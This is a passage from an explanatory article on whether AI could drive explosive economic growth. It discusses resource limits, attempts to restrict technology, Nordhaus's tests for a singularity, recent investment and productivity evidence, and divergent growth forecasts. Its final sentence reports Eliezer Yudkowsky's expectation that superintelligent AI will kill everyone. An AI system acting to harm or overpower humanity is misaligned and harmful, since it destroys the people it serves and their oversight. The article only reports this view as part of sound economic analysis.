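Land, energy and raw materials could also hold back growth, since investment can't increase all of them without limit. In the simple model, any input that can't grow with output reduces b. If such inputs accounted for a tenth of production, b would be 0.9 and the total would still be 1.22. They would have to account for almost a third to bring the total below 1. As in the weak-link problem, their share could rise as everything else became cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resources might limit growth, but complain that critics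 rarely calculate whether the limit would apply before or after growth reached 30% a year.

Governments might also prevent an explosion by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to work, partly because England failed to stop its technology from spreading during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machines. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws. The precedent is imperfect, because England was trying to keep a technology to itself, not to stop its use. The largest AI systems also need data centers, which are much harder to hide than a blueprint.

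### Looking for early signs

A new explosion might be visible in the structure of the economy before it raised world growth. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2015) models this and proposes tests for it. In the model, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information (computing and software) can replace conventional inputs such as labour. If replacement is easy, cheap computing takes over more and more of production, and the whole economy begins to grow as fast as computing does. If it is hard, the conventional inputs continue to limit growth.

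The tests look for three signs that the first process is under way: rising productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital, and a rising share of information technology in all capital. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. A forum post, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, takes this to mean not before 2100 and notes that productivity growth was slowing at the time instead of rising.

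Newer evidence is mixed. Erdil and Besiroglu cite US estimates that put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. The elasticity would have to be above 1 for machines to replace labour easily enough for Nordhaus's process to work, so this condition is still not met. Capital's share of income, which Erdil and Besiroglu assume is about 30%, is also far below the 100% it should approach.

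Investment in information technology fits an approaching singularity better. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent $155 billion on capital in 2022 and $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts for 2026 roughly double the 2025 figure. An AI explosion would require such a boom, but railways and telephone networks also attracted investment booms, and no singularity followed.

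Productivity is the most disputed sign. In February 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the view that US productivity growth had doubled in 2025 because companies were beginning to benefit from earlier spending on AI. A month later, an Economist article reprinted in The Nightly described the AI productivity boom as stalled. US productivity growth varies so much from year to year that one good year can't settle the dispute.

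Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates Nordhaus's tests with fixed rules for when each indicator counts as evidence of a take-off. It tracks several indicators at once so that no single series decides the result, and compares recent movements with longer trends. The Lab cautions that even readings that pointed to a take-off would not prove that explosive growth was coming. Capital's share of income, for example, can rise because companies face less competition. Most of the indicators could also look ordinary until shortly before a take-off, if a few essential tasks hold back growth until AI can do them.

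### What forecasters expect

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares forecasts of AI's effect on growth that differ by a factor of more than 200. In the low scenario, AI adds 1.25% to output over ten years, or about 0.12% a year. Growth reaches 30% a year or more in the high scenario, which is based on an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In the 2026 survey described earlier, most economists' forecasts were much closer to the low end, even for a scenario with very capable AI.

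These forecasts disagree mainly about how much work AI will do and how soon, so a low forecast and a high one can both be calculated correctly. An estimate that covers the tasks AI can profitably take over in the next decade will be small, for the reason shown in the first row of the weak-links table. A model that assumes AI can do everything will produce enormous growth, for the reason shown in the last row of the table before it.

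Wachter and Wachter try to infer companies' expectations from their spending. The five firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow enormously, so the spending makes sense only if they expect a large rise in productivity. Wachter and Wachter calculate that matching the investment projected through 2027 requires a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The method shows what the firms would have to believe for their spending to be rational, and firms have been wrong about booms before. It is also a poor guide to output as a whole, since a sector can become far more productive while the rest of the economy barely changes.

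Forecasters watching GWP might see an ordinary trend right up until the worst outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone, has said he mainly expects growth to continue at about 5% a year until then.
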